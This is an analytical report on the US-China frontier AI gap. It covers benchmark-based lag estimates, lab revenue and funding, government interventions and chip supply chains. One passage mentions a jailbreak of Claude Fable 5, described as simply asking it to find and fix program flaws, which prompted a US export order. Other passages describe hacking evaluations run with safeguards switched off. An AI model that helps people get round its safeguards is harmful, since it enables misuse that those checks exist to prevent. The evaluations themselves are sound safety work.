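| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71 | 32 | 39 |
| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 | 42 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 46 | not tested |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | 81 | 74 | 75 |
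| FrontierScience | Expert-level science | 79 | 74 | 75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96 | 90 | 91 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100 | 97 | 99 |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99 | 96 | 98 |

V4-Pro trails GPT-5.5 by more than 30 percentage points on three benchmarks and by 7 or less on the other six. GPT-5.5 solved every problem on OTIS-AIME 2025, so its odds of success there cannot be calculated. On the other eight benchmarks, its odds are at most about five times V4-Pro's, well below the factor of twelve. This is partly because that factor applies to single tasks, and most benchmarks include some tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail.

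Estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4-Pro was behind US models depended on whose tests were used. CAISI found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's published results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI's earlier evaluations showed a similar pattern. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 percent more of the software and hacking tasks than DeepSeek V3.1, the strongest of the three. CAISI (2025) then tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and called it only a modest improvement on V3.1. Kimi narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics competition, 93 percent to 92, but solved only 40 percent of the hacking tasks in the Cybench benchmark, compared with 73.5 percent for GPT-5.

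CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was a little over four months older. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI had earlier estimated an eight-month lag for V4-Pro, but it dropped the abstract reasoning test before assessing GLM-5.2, so the smaller gap does not necessarily show that China was catching up.

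For Kimi K3, the centre worked with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and tested only hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model must build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never managed to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

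The institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, and the two best American models in six and seven of theirs. The institutes did not convert these results into months. Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone, which makes it unusually uncertain.

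### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same kind of statistics as CAISI but works with whole benchmarks, and fits two numbers to each:

expected score = σ(slope × (ability − difficulty))

A benchmark's difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent on it, and its slope describes how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. Epoch anchors the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

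Epoch measures the lag by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date when the leading American model was no better. It counts differences of up to one point as a tie. From 2023 to December 2025, the lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. In China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University says China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and two to three months behind after it. By Epoch's measure, the gap was smaller than he says before the breakthrough and larger than he says afterward.

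Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and nearly all the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison covers mostly the same models as the one between the two countries. Yet Epoch AI found an average lag of only four months between January and May 2026, with a gap of 8 points. Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models*, from October 2025, reported a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

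Part of the difference between four months and seven comes from the rule for ties. In the 2026 comparison, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark data and refitted the index, and it counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the refits. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be strictly higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

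According to the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, ten American models set a new record on the index between September 2024 and February 2026. A Chinese model took between four and nine months to beat each of them, with an average of six and a half. This forward lag did not shrink steadily. By 1 September, no Chinese model had passed the next record-holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, which was then almost six months old.

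Epoch revises these scores as new results come in. DeepSeek V3.2, for example, rose from 144.6 points in an early version of the data to 146.5 in September. The frontier gains about 14 points a year, so two points equal about a month and a half of progress. Small changes in the lag therefore don't mean much.

### Arena votes and the trouble with percentages

Arena is a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. From the votes, Arena computes ratings like those of chess players. If two models have ratings A and B, the expected share of votes for the first is:

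P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−(A − B) ÷ 400))

Stanford University's AI Index 2026, an annual survey of the field, used Arena ratings to compare the two countries. The best American model had 1503 points and the best Chinese model had 1464. With a 39-point lead, the American model would win about 56 percent of votes between the two.

Expressing the 39-point lead as a percentage (39 divided by 1464, or 2.7 percent) means little because the zero of Arena's scale is arbitrary. If Arena subtracted 1,000 points from every rating, the same two models would stand at 503 and 464, and the lead would be 8.4 percent, even though the American model would still win 56 percent of votes.

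Bloomberg Intelligence's figures are easy to misread in the same way. According to China Daily, Bloomberg's analysts put the gap at 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May, and 3 percent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The gap may well be shrinking, but readers cannot convert a percentage difference in scores into months or odds without knowing how the scale works.

A point means almost the same on CAISI's scale as on Arena's, since 400 points is about ten times the odds on either. Yet CAISI found a gap of 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4-Pro, while the AI Index found a gap of 39 on Arena between the two countries' leading models. This is partly because the comparisons cover different models, but more because people on Arena ask many questions that both models answer well and can't easily check long or technical answers. Arena measures what users prefer, which matters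 commercially, but it will miss much of the difference on hard tasks.

The gap in Arena ratings has also narrowed and then widened again. Tunguz (2026), an investor, charted the best open and closed models and found that closed models were far ahead in 2023, but that the two groups were nearly level for most of a year after R1. Closed models then moved clearly ahead again with GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5.

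### Artificial Analysis and the lag in days

Artificial Analysis, the testing firm whose rankings made news when Kimi K3 came out, publishes an Intelligence Index that averages benchmark scores on a scale from 0 to 100, using weights the firm chooses. According to scaling01, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the total in July 2026. He considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general ability, because it doesn't account for each benchmark's difficulty.

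The firm also changes the benchmarks from one version to the next, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, therefore used the firm's separate Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first public closed model that scored at least as high.

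By this method, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026, when Moonshot published its weights. But customers had been able to use the model since 23 October, and counting from that date gives 52 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because time had passed. All three numbers are correct, so a writer can make China look closer or further behind by choosing a different date.

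### The same model by different measures

The table shows how many months three Chinese models lagged, counted from each model's first release. The Epoch column is based on the institute's September scores, with its one-point tie rule applied.

| Model | Developer's own results | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Epoch's index | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | about 2 | 2.2 | 6.5 | about 8 |
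| GLM-5.2 | 2 at most (coding only) | 3.4 | 6.9 | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | none given | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 | hacking only |

The Artificial Analysis figures for V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 come from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?*, and those for Kimi K3 come from scaling01. The tie rule again makes a large difference for V4-Pro, which scored less than a point below GPT-5. Epoch's scores give a lag of 6.5 months with the rule and 8.5 months without it.

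Most of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in the tests. The developers' results and the Artificial Analysis index give shorter lags than the two broader statistical fits. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

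This pattern may arise because developers of open models tune them more heavily to well-known benchmarks, as Epoch suspects, or because the private benchmarks happen to cover the kinds of task at which American labs are best. Each probably explains part of the difference. The private results still matter, because a model's users mostly bring tasks that its developer has never seen.

### Objections to the government's results

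CAISI's figures are the least favourable to China, and critics have several reasons to doubt them. One is that outsiders cannot inspect PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private. CAISI replies that public questions can leak into training data, in which case a high score may reflect memory. That is a good reason for private tests, but they also create an imbalance. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's through cloud services, so it had to send the private questions outside its own systems only for the American models. There is no evidence that anybody misused them. CAISI's result also does not depend only on tests it wrote, since ARC-AGI-2, where V4-Pro trailed by 33 points, comes from an independent foundation.

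The political objection is that a government is judging its own side. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan ordered these evaluations, and when the first one came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick declared that "American AI dominates", which greatly oversimplified the data. His department also has an interest in selling American technology. However, CAISI fixed its benchmark list before seeing V4-Pro's results, and it has published findings that favour Chinese models. More importantly, Epoch has no such mandate, and its scores put V4-Pro 6.5 to 8.5 months behind.

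The choice of tasks is a more serious problem, because no list of benchmarks is neutral. CAISI gave equal weight to five fields in the V4-Pro evaluation, so hacking counted for as much as all of mathematics. Without the hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 results, V4-Pro would look nearly level with GPT-5.5. Moonshot's selection for Kimi K3 favored its own model. By scaling01's count, 24 of the company's 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent work, and none tested hacking or long documents. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35. But it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Moonshot had left out.

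No list of benchmarks stays suitable for long. As models improve, they all approach full marks on the older tests, and this has already happened on CAISI's mathematics benchmarks. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore divides the years since 2022 into eras and uses the benchmarks that mattered in each.

The measured gap may also depend on how much computing each model is allowed. CAISI capped its agent tests at 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens per task, counting text that the model writes more heavily than text that it reads. Applying the same cap to every model is fair in one sense, but a customer who pays less per token may be happy to let a model work longer, so an equal budget in dollars could narrow the gap. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other testers', probably in part because of the caps. Scores can also depend on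 small details such as a model's instructions. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics until CAISI adopted the instructions that Z.ai recommended.

Ability scores leave out cost, which CAISI reports separately. In September 2025, it found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar performance. But DeepSeek's later V4-Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. A buyer may care more about cost than about an eight-month lag. However, scaling01 thinks that leaving out efficiency makes Kimi K3 look better than it is, because the model is very large and needs more reasoning than its American rivals to reach an answer.

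For the hacking tests, the institutes switched off the American models' outer safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. The scores therefore compare the models' capabilities, which is the right comparison for national rivalry, but they exaggerate what a typical American customer gets. For example, closed models refused to help Hugging Face against hackers.

### The gap in late 2026

All of these measures put the United States ahead, but they differ on how far. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points on 3 December and Claude Fable 5.2 had 368. Raschka's figure of 93 days refers to the older Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to reach K3.1 Pro's level. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. China was thus about three months behind the United States overall, but about three months ahead in open-weight models.

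The gap in Intelligence Index scores changed much faster. When K3.1 Pro came out in October, it scored 55 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58, as Willison noted. Artificial Analysis expected the release to cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. Six weeks later, after new releases from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Anyone who wrote in October that China had nearly caught up, or in December that it was falling far behind, was probably giving too much weight to when models were released.

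In September, Epoch scored Kimi K3 at 157.3 points and Claude Fable 5 at 162.5. The leading American model was last at K3's level in early March, so the lag had grown from 4.4 months at K3's release to almost six. CAISI's most recent overall figure was a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, and K3's hacking results were well below those of American models. The 39-point Arena gap in the AI Index corresponds to a narrow preference among users, although K3.1 Pro's low rank on Agent Arena suggests a wider gap in real work.

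The best Chinese models were probably about three months behind the best American ones on tasks that public benchmarks cover well, and closer to six months behind on broader tests. The gap may be longer for hacking and for work unlike the public benchmarks. Counting unreleased American models could make all of these gaps larger.

It is harder to say whether the lag is shrinking. On the Intelligence Index, yaroslavvb found that it fell from almost 10 months for DeepSeek V3 to between 2 and 3.5 months for 2026 models. Epoch's index shows no steady fall. In July, scaling01 extended the trend lines on both indexes and forecast that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch's. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach 9 months.

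One of scaling01's forecasts was that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview, roughly that of Claude Fable 5, in March 2027. By early November 2026, less than five months after Fable 5's release, K3.1 Pro had passed it on the Progress Index. The forecast was for Epoch's scale, on which Chinese models do worse, so it may still be right.

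## Who builds frontier models in each country

The three-to-six-month lag is between the best American model and the best Chinese one. The best American model nearly always comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. In China, the leading lab changes more often. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the country's top model on Arena in March 2026, and between April and July DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot each released a model that was arguably China's best.

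### The American labs

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) lists seven American model makers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI started as AI companies. Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia were already rich when they began building large models. Gul considers the frontier largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the releases of late 2026 fit that view.

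OpenAI has the largest consumer business, thanks to ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, sells mostly to companies, especially for programming. Google can fund its models with search advertising revenue and designs its own AI chips. The other four are less important at the frontier. xAI makes the Grok models, Meta has moved from Llama to a newer family called Muse, and Nvidia publishes the open-weight Nemotron models. Amazon makes closed models as well as the open-weight Ergo. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, and Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI.

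Spending data from the payments company Ramp indicate that OpenAI and Anthropic each get 80 percent of their business revenue from the top 1 percent of their business customers, according to 虎嗅网's *美国智库替中国AI算了一笔账，发现了一些有意思的洞见……* (2026). Anthropic depends on two coding tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, for almost a quarter of its revenue, and Cursor has already built one of its own models on Moonshot's weights.

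### The Chinese labs

China's best-known labs are start-ups. DeepSeek relied on trading profits from its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, until it took outside investment in 2026. Z.ai came out of Tsinghua University, sells largely to government bodies and companies, and listed its shares in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026. MiniMax, which makes consumer apps for text, sound and video, listed the next day. Moonshot is still private and has earned more than half its revenue abroad since late 2025. StepFun and Baichuan are smaller start-ups with their own model families.

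The large technology companies have more money and more users. Alibaba gives away most Qwen models and makes money by renting out the computers that run them. ByteDance's Doubao chatbot has 345 million monthly users, according to *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026). ByteDance also makes Seedance, one of the best models for generating video. Tencent uses AI mainly to sell more advertising. Baidu still develops Ernie, and Huawei, iFlytek and SenseTime also train models.

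Chinese companies from unrelated industries keep entering the AI model race. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, began releasing its MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text passing through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026 after training it entirely on Chinese chips, as Gul reports. The Information's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded* names the video-game maker miHoYo as another newcomer.

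The table gives each lab's annual recurring revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. The estimates come from the research firm Rhodium Group and mostly follow China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

| Lab | Origin | Main sources of money | Annual recurring revenue, mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Former OpenAI staff | Business customers, investors | $65 billion |
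| OpenAI | Non-profit research lab | Subscribers, business customers, investors | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | Social media | Advertising, e-commerce, loans | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | Online retail | Retail profits, cloud customers | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | Tsinghua University | Government and business customers, shareholders | $1.6–1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | Start-up | Users, investors | $1 billion |
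| MiniMax | Start-up | Users, shareholders | $0.8 billion |
| DeepSeek | Hedge fund | Trading profits, investors | $0.5 billion |

Seven Chinese developers (these six and Kuaishou, which makes the Kling video model) had about $10.7 billion in combined revenue, a tenth of the total for OpenAI and Anthropic. This comparison slightly understates the US lead because it leaves out Google. ByteDance and Alibaba account for 60 percent of the Chinese total, so revenue is much more concentrated than one would expect from the number of labs.

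The American lead has since grown. The Wall Street Journal put OpenAI's figure at about $50 billion at the end of November. Some Chinese labs are growing faster, though from a low base. Z.ai's revenue rose roughly twentyfold between January and August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026).

Low prices explain much of the difference. A standard task costs between 4 and 50 cents on most leading Chinese models and $2 to $4 on the best Claude models, according to Artificial Analysis estimates cited by 虎嗅网. Chinese consumers are also used to free services. Doubao reportedly takes in less than a million yuan a day, or under about $54 million a year, so nearly all of ByteDance's $4 billion must come from other AI products.

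### What $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion leaves out

The most quoted comparison of AI funding comes from Stanford's AI Index, which put private investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1, as Rogelberg (2026) reports in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*. These figures exclude what large companies spend from their own profits and loans, what Chinese state funds invest, and what parent companies give their own labs. They omit DeepSeek's entire budget, for example, because it had no outside investors in 2025.

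Company spending makes the biggest difference. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing*, from September 2026, estimates that 13 Chinese companies will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, 103 percent more than in 2025. That implies about 460 billion yuan for 2025, or roughly $65 billion, five times the private investment figure. In testimony to Congress, Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution fellow, put Microsoft's AI spending alone at about $80 billion in 2025. For 2026, Rhodium expects around $800 billion of data-centre investment in the United States. By this measure the American advantage is about 6 to 1. Adding private investment to these sums would count some money twice, because labs spend much of what investors give them on data centres.

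State funds look enormous at first. Over the past decade, Chinese government venture funds put $912 billion into strategic industries, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary from a Stanford research centre. But AI is only one of those industries. Rhodium estimates that state funds and related bodies provided about 25 percent of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026. If the share was the same in 2025 and the $12.4 billion contains none of it, the corrected total is:

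$12.4 billion ÷ 0.75 ≈ $16.5 billion

The ratio would still be 17 to 1. This check is rough because it leaves out cheap loans from state banks and support for chip factories.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan ($27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026. Investors had put 282 billion yuan (about $42 billion) into the whole Chinese AI sector by 21 August. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March alone, according to Global Neighbours.

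Neither country's companies are paying for this expansion out of current earnings. The free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in 2025 to minus 16 billion in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the figure for five big American companies fell from $191 billion to $14 billion. The American companies can more easily cover the shortfall by selling bonds, which raised most of the $163 billion they borrowed in those six months. Large Chinese companies rely on banks, and ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion from about 30 of them in September. Alibaba planned to raise 80 billion Hong Kong dollars by selling new shares, its first such sale since listing in Hong Kong, according to 虎嗅网's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026).

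The Chinese start-ups have few assets that a bank would lend against, so they need investors to stay optimistic. In the summer, investors valued DeepSeek at 163 times its annual revenue and Moonshot at 50 times, compared with 34 for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. The STAR 50, an index of technology shares on the Shanghai market where DeepSeek plans to list, then fell 43 percent between late July and 20 November (Stan, 2026, *China's AI financing gap*).

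DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, once said that chip bans were the problem and money never was. By November 2026 he was saying, "We simply can't afford to train the largest models." A month earlier DeepSeek had been raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's support, according to *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026), so even a round that was huge by Chinese standards had not solved the funding problem. Logan Wright, who co-wrote the Rhodium report, expects a lack of money to limit Chinese labs more than a lack of chips in the long run. The two are hard to separate, because a shortage of good chips also raises the price of computing.

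### Researchers

The United States still employs more AI researchers than any other country, but many of them came from China. According to Chan, as many as half the researchers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, were Chinese in 2022. Most who take jobs in the United States stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment found that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

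The AI Index found that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had fallen 89 percent since 2017, with an 80 percent drop in the past year. More still arrive than leave, but the country is adding researchers much more slowly.

China also relies less on American universities than it used to. An April 2025 Hoover Institution report, described by Rogelberg, examined the people behind DeepSeek's five main papers. Nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had also studied at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. DeepSeek is only one lab, and an unusual one, but it shows that a Chinese company can reach the frontier with people it hires in China.

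### Whether many labs are harder to beat than a few

Gul argues that having many frontier labs is a strength for China. If one or two Chinese companies fail, others remain at the frontier, and foreigners find it hard to guess which will release the next strong model. Different Chinese labs may also beat American ones in different areas, as ByteDance did in video.

DeepSeek took 15 months after R1 to produce V4, and Moonshot and Alibaba kept releasing strong models in the meantime. Chinese labs learn from one another because they publish so much. Chan notes that Z.ai and others adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention, which reduces the computing a model needs to read long texts.

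But a frontier model requires a great deal of computing in one place, and a country cannot combine the training runs of ten labs into one. Dividing Rhodium's spending estimates by the number of model makers gives a crude measure of how thinly each country's spending is spread. China's $139 billion comes to about $9 billion for each of the 15 companies that Gul names, while the American $800 billion comes to about $114 billion for each of seven. The sixfold gap between the countries therefore becomes a twelvefold gap per company. Actual spending is far less even, and much of it serves customers rather than training. Everlyn and colleagues report that one tenant leases a fifth of China's data-centre capacity, which they put at 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 in the United States.

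Competition has also kept Chinese developers' margins low. Z.ai's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, fell from 41 percent in 2025 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026, and MiniMax's fell from 25 to 18 percent. Anthropic's was about 65 percent. But OpenAI's was reportedly 39 percent in the first quarter, below Rhodium's estimate of 45 percent for DeepSeek in July, so competition is not the only reason for low margins. Still, OpenAI can raise more in one funding round than all its Chinese rivals together raise in most of a year.

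In 2024 Baidu's Robin Li argued that China needed only two or three really good models, according to NBR's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*. The "hundred-model war" of 2023 left only a handful of leading start-ups, though companies such as Meituan have since replaced some that dropped out.

Having many labs protects China when one company fails, but it helps much less when chips run short or share prices fall, because those problems affect every lab at once. The labs are also less independent than they appear, since Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent have invested in several of the start-ups. The United States does not rely on a single lab either. Three American labs overtook one another within weeks in late 2026, and Stanford counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in its latest survey. Having many labs makes China very hard to force out of the competition, but it probably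 slows the country's best lab in reaching first place.

### What Washington can order

Until 2026, the US government mostly asked its labs to cooperate voluntarily. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI had let the Commerce Department's testing centre, now called CAISI, examine new models before release, as the James Madison Institute notes. In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation was voluntary, and lawyers writing for Just Security argued that it had to be, because the president cannot create a licensing system without a law authorizing it.

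Ten days after the signing, on 12 June, the government used export-control law to order Anthropic to suspend all access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had been public for three days. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

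Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the reason for the directive. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a program and fix the flaws, which other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also do. Lawrence (2026) reports in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior administration official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns. The government published no technical evidence at the time, so outsiders could not judge who was right.

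Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. The newsletter also pointed out that the administration's motives were hard to judge because it already had a poor relationship with Anthropic. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

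On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of customers whom officials had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that such steps could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals abroad. Eighteen days without Fable 5 did little direct harm to an American lead of several months. The harm to foreign customers' trust may have been greater, since they learned that Washington could cut them off in an afternoon.

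The administration reportedly completed its framework in early August but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes it as voluntary in name only. That seems fair, because any lab that refuses to take part now does so knowing what happened to Anthropic. The framework leaves out open models, and Axios's *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes that it relies on developers' cooperation, which Washington cannot expect from Chinese labs. The US government therefore has more power over Anthropic's releases than over Moonshot's.

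### What Beijing can order

China has required advance permission for longer. Since 2023, companies have had to file every public-facing AI model with regulators before launch, which is why Baidu could not release Ernie Bot to the public until August that year. In *China's AI Landscape*, Qian examined more than 6,000 of these records, up to November 2025, and described the industry as "a free-for-all, not a central plan". Most of the filings cannot be for frontier models, but a government that wanted a few national champions would be unlikely to approve thousands of services. Registration lets Beijing control what reaches the public while companies decide what to build.

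The Chinese state has invested mainly in AI hardware. Since 2023, government funds have provided 47 percent of equity investment in Chinese AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, have provided another 14 percent. Private investors have paid for most models and applications. Rhodium expects this division to continue. DeepSeek may be an exception. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes market news, reported in May that the state's main chip fund would lead DeepSeek's first outside funding round.

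China restricts travel by its AI researchers, while the United States has no comparable restriction on its own. Since the beginning of 2026, leading AI specialists at private Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed approval to travel abroad. New rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on anyone whom officials consider a danger to China's industrial or technological security, as AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports. Later that month, Bloomberg's sources said that the spouses and children of some executives also needed permission, even for short holidays (吳, 2026, *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*). Such rules may keep knowledge in China, but they also give ambitious young researchers a reason to leave before they are important enough to need permission.

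The Chinese government has also intervened in business deals, making Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, according to InternetUA, citing Bloomberg. It also tells companies which chips to buy. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported, China's internet regulator told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, which a lab short of computing power would not choose to do.

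Singer and Sheehan argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025) that Beijing has alternated between control and growth since 2017, depending on how its leaders rate the country's technology and economy. Beijing has not made the labs adopt all its goals. Chan finds Chinese policymakers more interested in spreading AI through industry than in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task, but DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about pursuing AGI.

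### States or companies

Companies build the frontier models in both countries and decide what to train, what to charge and whether to publish the weights. In China, government-sponsored institutes in Beijing and Shenzhen helped build several of the largest models in the years before ChatGPT, but none of the leading Chinese models of 2026 came from such an institute.

The companies' interests also cross national lines. Moonshot has been negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of what they earn from offering Kimi K3 on their clouds, according to 虎嗅网. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, would then earn money from one of its competitors. Meanwhile, ByteDance and Alibaba compete for the same Chinese customers.

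American and Chinese labs were already competing over models, so neither government has yet had to direct them to. The governments compete over the conditions in which those labs work, deciding who may buy chips, who may travel and, increasingly, who may use a finished model. Beijing intervenes in more parts of a lab's business than Washington does, though the most severe single intervention so far was the American one of 12 June.

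## Computing power: who makes the chips and how they reach China

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs its chips in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them with Dutch machines, and South Korean companies supply most of the memory. China is building its own supply chain, but it still produces far fewer chips than Chinese labs want. The labs cover part of the shortfall with American chips that they buy legally, rent abroad or obtain from smugglers.

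### From design to electricity

Nvidia designs chips and writes the software that runs on them, but it owns no chip factories. Its products provide over 60 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Google and Amazon supply much of the rest with chips they design themselves.

TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. It prints circuits onto silicon wafers with ASML's EUV machines and cuts the wafers into pieces called dies. A die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so recent chips contain several. The logic dies do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung, sit next to them and hold the model's weights. The memory has to be fast because a model reads its weights repeatedly as it generates text, and the logic dies sit idle while they wait for data. Packaging, the last step, joins the pieces with thousands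 of tiny wires. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two logic dies and eight stacks of memory. Logic, memory and packaging are all in short supply, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each the leading chip designers use.

Several of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few suppliers hold them that they, or their governments, can deny them to others.

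| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can cut off supply |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands, United States |
| Making logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea, United States |
| Packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, United States |
| Data centres and electricity | Many | None from outside |

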